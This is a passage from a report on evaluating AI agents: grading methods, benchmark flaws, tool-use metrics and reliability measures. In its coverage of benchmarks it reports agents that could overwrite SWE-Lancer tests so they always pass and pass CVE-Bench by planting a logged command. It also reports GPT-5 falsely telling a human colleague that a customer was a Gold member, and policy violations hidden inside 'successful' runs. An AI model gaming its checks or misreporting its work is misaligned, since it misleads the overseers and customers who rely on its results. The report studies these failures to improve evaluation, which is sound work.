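One of the four objections to wider evaluation that Jafari Meimandi and colleagues answer is that human-centred measures are too subjective to trust. They reply that users' experience determines whether people adopt a system, and that established questionnaires correlate strongly with deployment outcomes, though they give no figures for the correlation. The objection is partly valid for loose ratings. Raters can disagree about what a criterion means, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) warns that paid annotators and actual users can judge the same system differently. The objection is much weaker for measures of behaviour. For example, the shop could plant 20 wrong refunds among the agent's proposals and count how many its staff catch.

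Jafari Meimandi and colleagues reject the view that safety should be left to regulators. They argue that early design decisions shape an agent's risks, so waiting for regulation is dangerous. Regulators also depend on developers' tests. Paskov and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires evaluations of frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose ones, and that laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations. But regulators are unlikely to test individual deployments, for example by staging frauds against one shop's refund agent.

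The complaint that more metrics slow development should be taken more seriously than it is. The reply is that teams can start with a few core metrics and add others later, and that finding problems early saves time, but there are no data to support this. Interviews by van der Maden and colleagues partly support the complaint, because teams often collected results but could not tell whether the prompt, the document search or the model was at fault. Some practitioners chose to keep only the metrics they could act on.

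However, these teams were trying to improve a product rather than decide whether to launch one. If a third of staged frauds succeed, the shop should not launch its agent, even if its engineers don't know how to fix the problem. One interviewee said evaluation should be proportional to what is at stake. By that rule, an agent that can refund at most $20 needs less testing than one with no limit.

Finally, differences between domains make it difficult to share tests, but two companies can still share a framework if they ask the same nine questions and use different tests to answer them. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues could not use a standard benchmark because its tools and dialogue differed for each client. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a shared core with additions for each sector. Rystrøm and colleagues show that it is at least possible to write such additions. They used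 theories of public administration to derive criteria for public-sector benchmarks. No benchmark met all the criteria, and they advise public bodies to treat a missing dimension as a limit on what they can learn from a benchmark.

### One paper need not cover everything

A better objection than these four is that a paper that measures only how often agents complete refunds does nothing wrong, provided it claims nothing more. A plan can combine narrow sources, so only the combined evidence behind a deployment has to cover the dimensions that the decision depends on. On this view, we can learn very little from counts of papers about how well companies evaluate the agents they deploy.

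This objection is largely right, so an auditor should rate the evaluation plan for a single deployment decision, not each paper or benchmark that the plan cites. A coding benchmark can score 0 for human-centred factors without being at fault, but if the plan for an agent that works alongside staff scores 0, someone needs to fill that gap.

However, the evidence must all apply to the agent being deployed. Suppose the shop's plan combines a benchmark result for the same model in a different scaffold, a fraud test from before the agent could make payments, and a satisfaction survey from a hotel that uses the same supplier. The plan would appear to cover task completion, safety and human-centred factors, but none of the evidence is about the agent that the shop wants to deploy. Tabassi and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot replace pilots, staged attacks or monitored trials in the setting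 where the agent will work.

Dividing the work also fails if everyone leaves the same part to someone else. If few researchers study real users, the shop will find few user studies to rely on and will have to run its own.

A purely technical evaluation can be enough for some decisions. A company might use an agent to sort old, non-confidential log files overnight on an isolated machine with no users. It needs to know whether the sorting is correct and what it costs. The same evaluation is inadequate as support for a conclusion about something it did not measure. This is the main complaint of Jafari Meimandi and colleagues, who call industry's claims of double-digit productivity gains premature. A completion rate cannot support such a claim because it does not include the time people spend checking the agent's work.

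### Did missing measurements cause deployments to fail?

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues also make the stronger claim that systems with good technical scores failed in practice because nobody had measured the other dimensions. They support it with cases from health, finance and retail, but several of the sources they list do not seem to match what they report.

| What the paper reports | The source it lists | The difficulty |
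|---|---|---|
| Medical triage systems with strong laboratory results made "little to no difference" in clinics | A magazine article from July 2021 on AI tools for detecting covid | The tools are older than today's language-model agents |
| Projected returns fall by 70–80% when hospitals downgrade a system to an advisory role | An article on health systems' AI plans for 2025, dated February 2016 | The date cannot be right, and the title concerns plans rather than results |
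| Investment systems deteriorated within months of deployment | An article on AI and market volatility, placed in a human-resources journal | The title concerns markets as a whole, not the performance of one system |
| Realised returns are often less than 25% of forecasts | A McKinsey report on the economic potential of generative AI | Judging by its title, this is itself a forecast |

Wrong dates and journal names may be clerical errors, and a source can contain more than its title suggests. Even so, these figures need better support before anyone repeats them.

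The better-known cases have a different weakness, because the missing test was often technical. McDonald's tried an AI system for taking drive-through orders and shut it down after repeated errors. It once added 260 Chicken McNuggets to an order. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues attribute the failure to customer experience and poor fit with the setting. But an agent that gets the order wrong has failed to complete its task, and a realistic test of order accuracy could have shown this. The headline of the newspaper article they cite describes McDonald's as ending "tests". If the system was still being tested, the field trial worked as intended, since it exposed the errors and the company acted on them.

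In another case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about fares. This too was an error in the answer itself, and a chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent by CHAI's definition. A customer manipulated the delivery company DPD's chatbot into swearing and writing a poem critical of the company. The relevant dimension here is safety, because an evaluator could have tried the same sort of manipulation before launch.

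Even accurate, well-chosen examples of failure would not establish what caused the failures, because successful deployments may have the same gaps. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, looked at three projects that McKinsey had presented as successes: modernising a bank's old software, checking market-research data and drafting credit-risk memos. The reported benefits included productivity gains of 20 to 60 per cent for the memos and more than half the time and effort saved on the software. Shukla found no published results on trust or fairness for the software and data projects, and none on fairness for the memos.

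If successful and failed projects lack the same measurements, their absence cannot by itself explain the failures. The missing dimensions may still be important. The companies may have measured them privately, and a project that saves time could still be treating some loan applicants unfairly.

Cases like these can show that a system with good test results may still fail in use, and they can suggest tests to add. To blame a failure on a missing measurement, an auditor would have to show that the test would have revealed the fault before launch and that the company would have acted on the result. The DPD case meets the first condition fairly well, since a short session of deliberate provocation would probably have revealed the fault. To find out how often such gaps cause failures, researchers would need to choose a sample of deployments before the outcomes were known and record what each company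 had measured.

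## Task completion, trajectory quality and tool use

Almost every evaluation plan for an agent includes a success rate, and many plans log tool calls, so an auditor will seldom have to give a 0 for task completion or tool use. Checking whether the scores are right is harder. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong et al., 2026) describes how benchmarks first measured whether single calls were correct, then whether whole tasks succeeded, and recently also whether the agent follows rules along the way.

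### Four ways to score a finished task

To score task completion, an evaluator needs a record of the environment's state after the agent stops, the agent's final message and a description of what a correct run would have produced. Evaluators commonly compare these in four ways.

A final-state check compares the database after a run with the state that a correct run would leave. It works badly when the correct result is no change. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38 per cent of the airline tasks in τ-bench are impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse and leave the database alone, so a program that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks. That program scored 38 per cent, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35 per cent.

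Evaluators usually test coding agents by running hidden tests on a repair that the agent wrote without seeing them. If the tests miss important cases, wrong repairs pass. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 24 per cent of the top 50 leaderboard positions on SWE-bench Verified were incorrect for this reason. The agent must also be unable to change the tests. SWE-Lancer, another coding benchmark, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. It could have scored 100 per cent without doing any of the work by replacing each test with one that always passes. Even a repair that passes sound tests may be of little use. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the software's maintainers would reject half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass.

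Answer matching checks whether the agent's reply contains an expected word or number. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from τ²-Bench, a later version of τ-bench, in which a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the others cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the grader failed it because the reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. Matching can also pass an agent that hasn't picked out the answer, because a reply that copies out the whole database will usually include it.

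An LLM judge reads the reply, and sometimes the whole trajectory, and decides whether the agent succeeded. It can accept answers worded differently from a fixed reference answer, but its verdicts vary. In LiveMCPBench, which tests agents with a large collection of tools, a model writes new grading criteria for each task every time the benchmark runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent on the same 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. The agent also behaves differently each time, so not all of this spread comes from the judge.

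For the comparison below, three experts read the full records of 496 runs and decided whether the agent had achieved what the user wanted. They disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs, or 18.5 per cent.

| Benchmark | Main grading method | Runs reviewed | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, retail | Database state and checks on the reply | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| BFCL v4 | Form of the calls and state of a simulator | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
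| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

These rates are only a rough guide, because each benchmark was run with one agent and another agent would make different mistakes. But they show that fixed checks can be wrong as often as a judge. In BFCL v4, for example, agents failed over differences in punctuation and over data unrelated to the task.

Vaghasiya and colleagues recommend combining the methods by running fixed checks first and then having an LLM judge rate only what a program cannot check. The judge cannot overturn a failed check. Their benchmark, Tool-Veritas, works this way. Its verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 runs and were too strict in the other 19. They tested their own design on their own tasks, so this result does not prove that the design is better. The order still makes sense for the refund agent, because a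 program can confirm that the right amount reached the right customer before a judge considers whether the explanation was clear.

A plan earns a 2 for task completion if it scores the result of each task against stated conditions, but it can earn this rating even if the grader is unreliable. An evaluator can quickly spot a weak test by running an agent that does nothing and looking at its score. The evaluator should also write a correct solution by hand and check that it passes.

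### When the answer key is wrong

A grader can work as designed and still fail a correct agent if the expected result is wrong. Two teams checked each of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. A team from Amazon AGI found faults in 24 of them. Kirgis and colleagues, who learned of that work only after finishing their own, found faults in 25, including 20 that the Amazon team had also identified.

In nine of the 25 tasks that Kirgis and colleagues rejected, the answer key conflicts with the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel a ticket that does not qualify for cancellation. Another eight give the simulated customer ambiguous instructions. The remaining eight have errors in the database, the tools or the grading, such as a passenger whose name differs between records.

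Kirgis and colleagues then rescored 13 agents without the faulty tasks. The average share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. Both figures amount to about ten tasks, because removing the faulty ones cut the benchmark from 50 tasks to 25. The agents had consistently completed almost none of the faulty tasks, so that half of the benchmark had mostly added failures.

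The corrected figure may somewhat overstate the agents' performance. The search began with tasks that nearly every agent failed, and the written procedure for the LLM judges used in the search covered only failed runs. This approach finds tasks that are unfairly hard but misses tasks that are too easy, including those an agent can pass by doing nothing. The judges also attributed failures to the benchmark too often. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, and the researchers agreed with it on 23.

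A company's own test cases need the same kind of review. If the shop uses past refund tickets as its answer key, every refund an employee wrongly granted counts as a correct answer.

### What the Agentic Benchmark Checklist asks

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, published reports of faults and their own experience of building benchmarks. The checklist has three parts:

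- **Task validity:** an agent should be able to complete a task if, and only if, it has the ability that the task is meant to test. The evaluator should keep the answers out of the agent's reach, clear leftover data between tasks, verify the answer key and show that a solution exists.
- **Outcome validity:** the grader should pass a run if, and only if, the agent completed the task. A final-state check should accept every correct end state and also look for unwanted changes elsewhere. An LLM judge needs evidence that it is accurate, consistent with itself and in agreement with people.
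- **Reporting:** the developers should publish the data and code, describe known flaws and estimate their effect, report statistical uncertainty and compare the results with suitable baselines.

They applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some of the flaws had large effects on scores. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points because its tests varied the input's values but not its shape or memory layout. In OSWorld, 13 of 46 browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

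The checklist can also help developers repair a benchmark. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit weaknesses in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader looked for a particular command in the database log, but the command could appear there without having run. Agents could pass by putting it anywhere in a query, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points until the developers fixed the check.

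Some developers now publish their own assessments against the checklist. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve on published machine-learning results, addresses all three parts and identifies the lack of a human baseline as its main gap. An auditor can ask a supplier for a similar statement, which would be evidence of validity but not of coverage.

### Reference paths and rules

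To score trajectory quality, an evaluator needs the complete log, including the agent's instructions and what each tool returned. According to Kirgis and colleagues, missing context is the most common obstacle to analysing logs.

The simplest method compares the agent's steps with a reference path. Suppose the shop's reference path is to check the customer's identity, look up the order, read the refund policy and pay the refund. A cautious agent reads the policy first, then does the other three steps in order. A hasty agent checks the identity, looks up the order, pays the refund and only then reads the policy. Neither matches the reference path, but only the hasty agent did anything wrong. Vaghasiya and colleagues call this fault in the method trajectory lock-in and list it among the reasons benchmarks fail agents that have done the job.

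Partial credit does not solve the problem. Mohammadi and colleagues describe a metric called progress rate, which measures how far the agent has advanced compared with the expected trajectory, but the evaluator still has to define that trajectory in advance.

Rules leave the agent more freedom. For example, under the rule "no payment before the agent has checked the identity and read the policy", the cautious agent passes and the hasty one fails. A program can check rules about order and amounts, while rules about what the agent tells the customer usually need a judge. But somebody has to think of the rules, and these checks miss any mistake the rules don't cover.

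### Successes that break the rules

Cao and colleagues checked rules of this kind on τ-bench and found violations in 27 to 78 per cent of successful runs. They call such runs corrupt successes. GPT-5 judged each run by answering six yes-or-no questions: whether the agent's actions, its statements about the policy, its claims about what it had done and the data it reported were each correct, and whether it respected the customer's wishes and answered their questions.

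The resulting score, called gated success, is the product of the six answers (1 for yes, 0 for no) and the benchmark's own result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so a single no turns a success into a failure.

| Agent | Retail, original | Retail, gated | Airline, original | Airline, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

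On the retail tasks, Mistral has a higher original score than Kimi but a lower gated score. A shop that looked only at completed tasks would have preferred Mistral, even though it broke a rule in about three-quarters of the tasks it completed.

In one of these runs, an airline customer with an ordinary membership claimed to be a Gold member and demanded compensation. GPT-5 looked up her account, which showed the ordinary membership, but wrote in its handover note to a human colleague that she was a Gold member. The database had not changed, so the benchmark recorded a success. An employee who trusted the note might have paid her compensation she was not due.

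The models made different types of errors, and knowing which could help a shop decide what safeguards to add. In the airline runs, Kimi's violations mostly concerned the policy. Mistral often misreported data as well, for example by inventing flights or getting refund amounts wrong. GPT-5 was the only model that took forbidden actions more often than it misdescribed the rules.

The researchers read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed 94 to 95 per cent of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms. They describe checking only violations that the judge reported, so it is less clear how many violations it missed.

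The gate also gives an invented departure time the same weight as an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues suggest weighting violations by risk in future. The benchmark itself partly caused a few of the recorded violations. In one case, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered a new booking. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent could not make the booking, and the judge recorded a broken promise. If the agent had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed it for changing the database.

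Vaghasiya and colleagues' experts found the τ²-Bench retail grader too strict in eight runs and too lenient in only three. Their results don't necessarily contradict the findings above, because the two teams defined success differently. The experts asked whether the user's objective had been met, while Cao and colleagues also required the agent to behave properly. A run that refunded the right customer without an identity check would probably pass the experts' test and fail Cao and colleagues' gate. A plan should state which definition its success rate uses.

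### Labels for individual steps

A more detailed method is to judge every step. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran five models on each of 200 tasks from four benchmarks, producing 1,000 trajectories with 8,509 steps. Two experts independently labelled each step +1 if it was correct and advanced the task, 0 if it was reasonable but made little difference, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. The 0 label covers exploration, such as opening a valid web address that is unavailable.

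A mistake also counts against the later steps that depend on it, until the agent corrects it. Suppose the refund agent takes eight steps. It opens the wrong order at step 3, spends steps 4 and 5 working out a refund for that order, and corrects itself at step 6. Steps 3 to 5 all get −1, so five of the eight steps are correct. If the experts judged each step on its own, they might mark seven as correct.

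The two experts agreed on 89.1 per cent of the steps. They could see labels suggested by three language models, which might have made their answers more alike. When a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without these suggestions, it matched the original labels on 84 per cent of the steps, so the suggestions probably had a modest influence.

Successful runs also contained wrong steps, which made up 8 per cent of the steps in τ²-Bench and 14 per cent in HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark. Meanwhile, 47 per cent of the steps in failed τ²-Bench runs were correct. The share of correct steps is a poor way to rank agents. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early and so had less time to make further mistakes. Fan and colleagues therefore also recorded where the first error occurred.

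People cannot label every step of every test, so Fan and colleagues measured how well 20 language models could label steps instead. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview in its thinking mode, gave the same label as the experts on 81.6 per cent of steps. It agreed with the experts about where the first error occurred, or that there was none, in only 65.8 per cent of trajectories. The two models examined most closely tended to label too many steps as correct. Relying on one LLM judge to label steps may therefore overstate trajectory quality.

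Giving each judge a narrower question may help. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) divides evaluation into the agent's goal, plan and actions, with a specialised judge for each metric. These judges were much better at detecting errors and locating them than a single judge of the whole trajectory, and their verdicts were consistent over repeated runs. These results come from the method's developers, so a shop should test such judges on its own logs before relying on them.

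A plan gets a 2 for trajectory quality if it scores steps or rules separately from the outcome, and a 1 if it only stores the logs. Two signs of a weak test are that it accepts only one path and that people read the logs only after a failure, which means they never see a corrupt success.

### The decisions behind a tool call

An agent has to decide whether to call a tool, which one to call, what arguments to pass and in what order to make the calls. To score these decisions, the evaluator records each call with its arguments and the tool's response. Mohammadi and colleagues describe metrics for each decision.

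| Decision | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Invocation accuracy | How often the agent is right to call a tool or to do without one |
| Which tool | Selection accuracy | How often it picks the right tool from those available |
| Which arguments | Parameter F1 | How far its arguments match the reference |
| Which tools over the whole task | Node F1 | How far its set of tools matches the reference |
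| In what order | Edge F1 | How far the links from one call to the next match the reference |

F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's items that are also in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference items that the agent produced. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it reaches 1 only if the agent produces every reference item and no others. The names "node" and "edge" come from drawing the plan as a graph, with tools as the nodes and the links between them as the edges.

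Here is an invented example. Order 4127 contained a kettle for $38 and a mug for $22, and only the kettle arrived broken.

| Call | Correct arguments | The agent's arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Check identity | customer: the sender | customer: the sender |
| Look up order | order: 4127 | order: 4127 |
| Read policy | topic: damaged goods | topic: damaged goods |
| Pay refund | order: 4127, amount: 38 | order: 4127, amount: 60 |

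Every call is well formed, and $60 is below the shop's limit of $100. The agent picked the right tool in all four calls, so selection accuracy is 100 per cent and node F1 is 1. All three links between the calls match, so edge F1 is also 1. Parameter F1 is 1 if it counts only the names of the arguments, because all five are correct. If it counts each name together with its value, four of the five pairs match, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8.

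The shop has still paid $22 too much. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that checking a call's syntax can miss wrong values, and recommend executing the call and checking the result. Even the score of 0.8 makes the mistake look minor, because it gives the refund amount the same weight as the policy topic. The shop should report errors in amounts and order numbers separately.

Edge F1 has the same weakness as reference paths. The cautious agent and the hasty agent both use all four tools, so each has a node F1 of 1. Each shares only one of three links with the reference path, the one from the identity check to the order lookup, so each has an edge F1 of 0.33. Their scores are the same although only the hasty agent paid before reading the policy. The metric is more useful if the links represent real dependencies, such as "payment requires the policy", instead of the order in which someone happened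 to write the steps.

### Clear requests and vague ones

*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies similar metrics to 5,670 queries and 1,228 tools from ten areas, including travel, finance and online shopping. Tasks whose tool calls do not depend on each other have a simple and a hard version. The simple version states what the user needs, and the hard version only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a "good record" instead of hotels sorted by review score. An exact match means that the agent chose all the reference tools and no others. The benchmark scores the tools' arguments separately.

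| Model | Exact match, simple | Exact match, hard | Correct answer, simple | Correct answer, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 84.6% | 44.5% | 90.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 44.2% | 91.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 81.7% | 15.5% | 83.4% | 38.0% |

GPT-5 mini chose tools almost as well as the other two models on simple requests but much worse on hard ones. A shop that tested only clearly worded requests might not notice the difference, but its customers are more likely to write that the kettle "came in bits" than to ask for a refund under the damaged-goods policy.

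On the hard requests, GPT-5 mini gave the correct answer more than twice as often as it chose exactly the right tools. It may have called extra tools, found another valid route or answered from what it already knew. He and colleagues note that language models can answer from existing knowledge even after calling the wrong tool. A plan should therefore score tool choice and task completion separately.

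These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher, but the failures are still worth testing for. Models confused similar tools, ignored required arguments, made unnecessary calls and misread indirect requests. Performance fell most sharply when tasks needed five tools rather than three, so a test with only short tasks may be misleading.

Some companies have too many tools to list in a prompt, so a search program first picks a shortlist. In tests by He and colleagues with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, the shortlist for hard requests contained fewer than 60 per cent of the necessary tools, and exact matches fell below 4 per cent. Unless an evaluation plan scores the shortlist separately, a company might replace the model when it needs to fix the search.

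A plan gets a 2 for tool use if it scores the choice of tools and the values of their arguments separately from task success, and a 1 if its tasks merely require tools. A test is weak if it checks only whether calls are well formed, or if the requests name the tool the agent should use.

### Questions for the plan

Auditors should ask for the task files, the grading rules and a sample of logs, because they can't answer most of these questions from a summary score.

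| Dimension | Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | What does an agent that does nothing score? | Nobody has tried it |
| Task completion | Who checked the expected results against the current policy? | Past tickets serve as the answer key without review |
| Task completion | How often does the LLM judge agree with people on this company's cases? | The only figure comes from another benchmark |
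| Trajectory quality | Which rules must every run obey, whatever path it takes? | The test accepts only one path |
| Trajectory quality | Who reads the logs of successful runs? | People review only failures |
| Trajectory quality | Do the logs include instructions, tool responses and notes to colleagues? | They list only the names of the tools |
| Tool use | Does the test compare amounts and account numbers with the correct values? | It checks only the form of the call |
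| Tool use | Do some tasks require the agent not to call a tool? | Every task ends in an action |
| Tool use | Do the requests resemble what customers write? | They name the tool or the policy |

The auditor should also ask people to regrade a sample of runs. The experts who worked with Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 hours on 496 runs, or about 11 minutes per run, so 50 runs would take the shop about nine hours. Suppose the refund agent passed 80 per cent of its tests, and the shop rereads 25 passes and 25 failures chosen at random. It finds that 5 of the passes should have been failures and 2 of the failures should have been passes. The corrected success rate is 0.80 × 20/25 + 0.20 × 2/25, or about 66 per cent. This estimate is rough because the sample has only 25 passes. The true share of wrong passes could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent, so if the decision is close, the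 shop should reread more passes.

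## Reliability across runs, conditions and time

Even a correctly graded success rate is an average, so it can hide how dependable an agent is. Suppose the shop tries two agents on the same 100 refund requests. The steady agent always gets the same 90 right and the other 10 wrong, while the erratic agent gets each request right nine times out of ten. Both have a success rate of 90 per cent, but the shop can find the ten requests that the steady agent gets wrong and pass them to staff. The erratic agent may fail on any request, and repeating the test would produce different failures.

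### pass@k and pass^k

The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for work such as customer service, where companies need the same result every time.

| Measure | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate (k = 1) | 90% | 90% |
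| pass@8 | 90% | Almost 100% |
| pass^8 | 90% | 43% |

If eight customers sent the erratic agent the same request, the chance that it would treat all eight correctly is 0.9 to the power of 8, or 43 per cent. The pass@k measure is useful when somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has to pass tests. It is of little use to the shop, because any wrong refunds have already been paid out by the time the agent gets one right.

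To estimate pass^k, an evaluator runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if the refund agent succeeds in four of five attempts, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k), which is 1 here because no pair consists of two failures. The evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

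Milletarì and Kundu (2026) show in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that raising the observed success rate on a task to the power of k, which gives 0.64 for the task above, overestimates pass^k on average. Using the success rate for the whole test is a worse mistake, since it would give the steady agent a pass^8 of 43 per cent instead of 90. Real agents usually fall between the two invented agents. In the original τ-bench tests, GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the retail tasks and had a pass^8 of about 25 per cent, whereas its pass^8 would have been 2 per cent if every task had been equally hard for it.

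All these estimates assume that the runs are independent, but *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often are not. For instance, a refund left in the database by one run can change what the agent finds in the next.

A low pass^k can also mean that the agent is weak rather than inconsistent. To separate the two, *SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^k by the success rate. With k = 8, this ratio is 1 for the steady agent and 0.48 for the erratic one. For GPT-5 in the retail tests by Cao and colleagues, with k = 4, it is 0.58 ÷ 0.79, or 0.73.

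### How far results move between runs

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran three coding models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two scaffolds and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. The best and worst scores from ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the randomness to zero did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences.

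Differences between runs grow as the model works. Two runs of the same model typically diverged within the first 1 per cent of the text. In one pair, the model wrote that it would "search" for a piece of code in one run and "check" the source code in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its repair in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and succeeded.

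One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, completed 34.4 per cent of the tasks on average with the scaffold used in its training. It completed 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5 per cent all five times.

An agent's average score can stay stable while its results on individual tasks change. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated 50 tasks and found that results varied on 18 to 46 per cent of them, depending on the model. The average score hardly moved because gains and losses cancelled out. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once in five repeats, only 12 passed every time.

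Across 23,392 runs, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell more than proportionally as tasks became longer and more complex. If the shop tests only refunds for a single item, it will probably overestimate how consistently the agent handles a dispute over three deliveries.

### Why repeated runs are not extra tasks

Someone who runs 20 tasks 20 times has 400 results, but they say much less about new requests than results from 400 different tasks would. Milletarì and Kundu split the variance of the average success rate into two parts:

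variance = B ÷ M + W ÷ (M × N)

M is the number of tasks and N is the number of runs per task. B is the variance in the agent's true success rate across tasks, and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only W's contribution to the uncertainty in the average score, while more tasks reduce the contributions of both B and W.

In a simulated example of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, the average score was 48 per cent with a standard error of 7.3 points, giving a 95 per cent interval of about 14 points either way. Treating the 400 results as separate tasks would have narrowed the interval to 5 points either way. The standard error formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work, so it can't correct for choosing only easy tasks.

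A perfect record on one task is also weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because an agent that succeeds 55 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of passing five attempts out of five.

Comparing two agents takes more runs than people tend to expect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical level of variation in their data, an evaluator needs 2 runs of each agent to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points, 9 runs for a difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for 1 point. These figures are for a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, scores would vary about three times as much from run to run, and detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 15 runs of each agent.

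### The Princeton reliability study

Repeating a task under identical conditions reveals only one kind of unreliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve metrics in four groups, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous.

| Group | Question | What the metrics compare or count |
|---|---|---|
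| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing when it repeats a task? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Success with tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests |
| Predictability | Does its confidence indicate when it will fail? | Stated confidence against actual results |
| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | Runs without violations, severity of violations |

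Their overall score averages the first three groups and leaves safety out, so that rare but severe harm stays visible.

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. With five runs, it scores 0.36 for four successes and 0.04 for three. The steady agent's true score would be 1 and the erratic agent's 0.64. Since an agent that fails every time also scores 1, the figure means little without the success rate. Using only five runs also slightly overstates an inconsistent agent's consistency. A task that it passes half the time at random scores 0.2 on average, although its true score is 0. An earlier version of the paper stated this calculation wrongly, so auditors should check which version a supplier used.

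Fault robustness is the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. If the refund agent completes 80 per cent of requests normally and 72 per cent when its tools sometimes fail, its fault robustness is 0.9.

Calibration measures how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The evaluator groups the runs by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and subtracts the average gap, weighted by group size, from 1. For example, an agent might state 90 per cent confidence in 60 refunds and get 45 (75 per cent) right, and state 60 per cent confidence in another 40 and get 24 (60 per cent) right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so calibration is 1 − (0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.91.

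An agent can be well calibrated without indicating which tasks it is likely to fail. If it succeeds on 70 per cent of refunds and states 70 per cent confidence in every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell which refunds to check. The study therefore also measures discrimination: across all pairs of one successful and one failed task, the share in which the agent was more confident about the successful one.

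Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026. They used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, which require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning, and the 26 airline tasks in τ-bench that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task five times, sometimes with typing errors and abbreviations, and they changed date formats and the names of data fields. In the fault test, each tool call had a 20 per cent chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout. After each run, they asked the agent how confident it was.

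Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of releases. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, while success rates rose steadily on both. Calibration improved noticeably. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. Outcome consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Some models also did noticeably worse on reworded requests. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the scores of individual agents.

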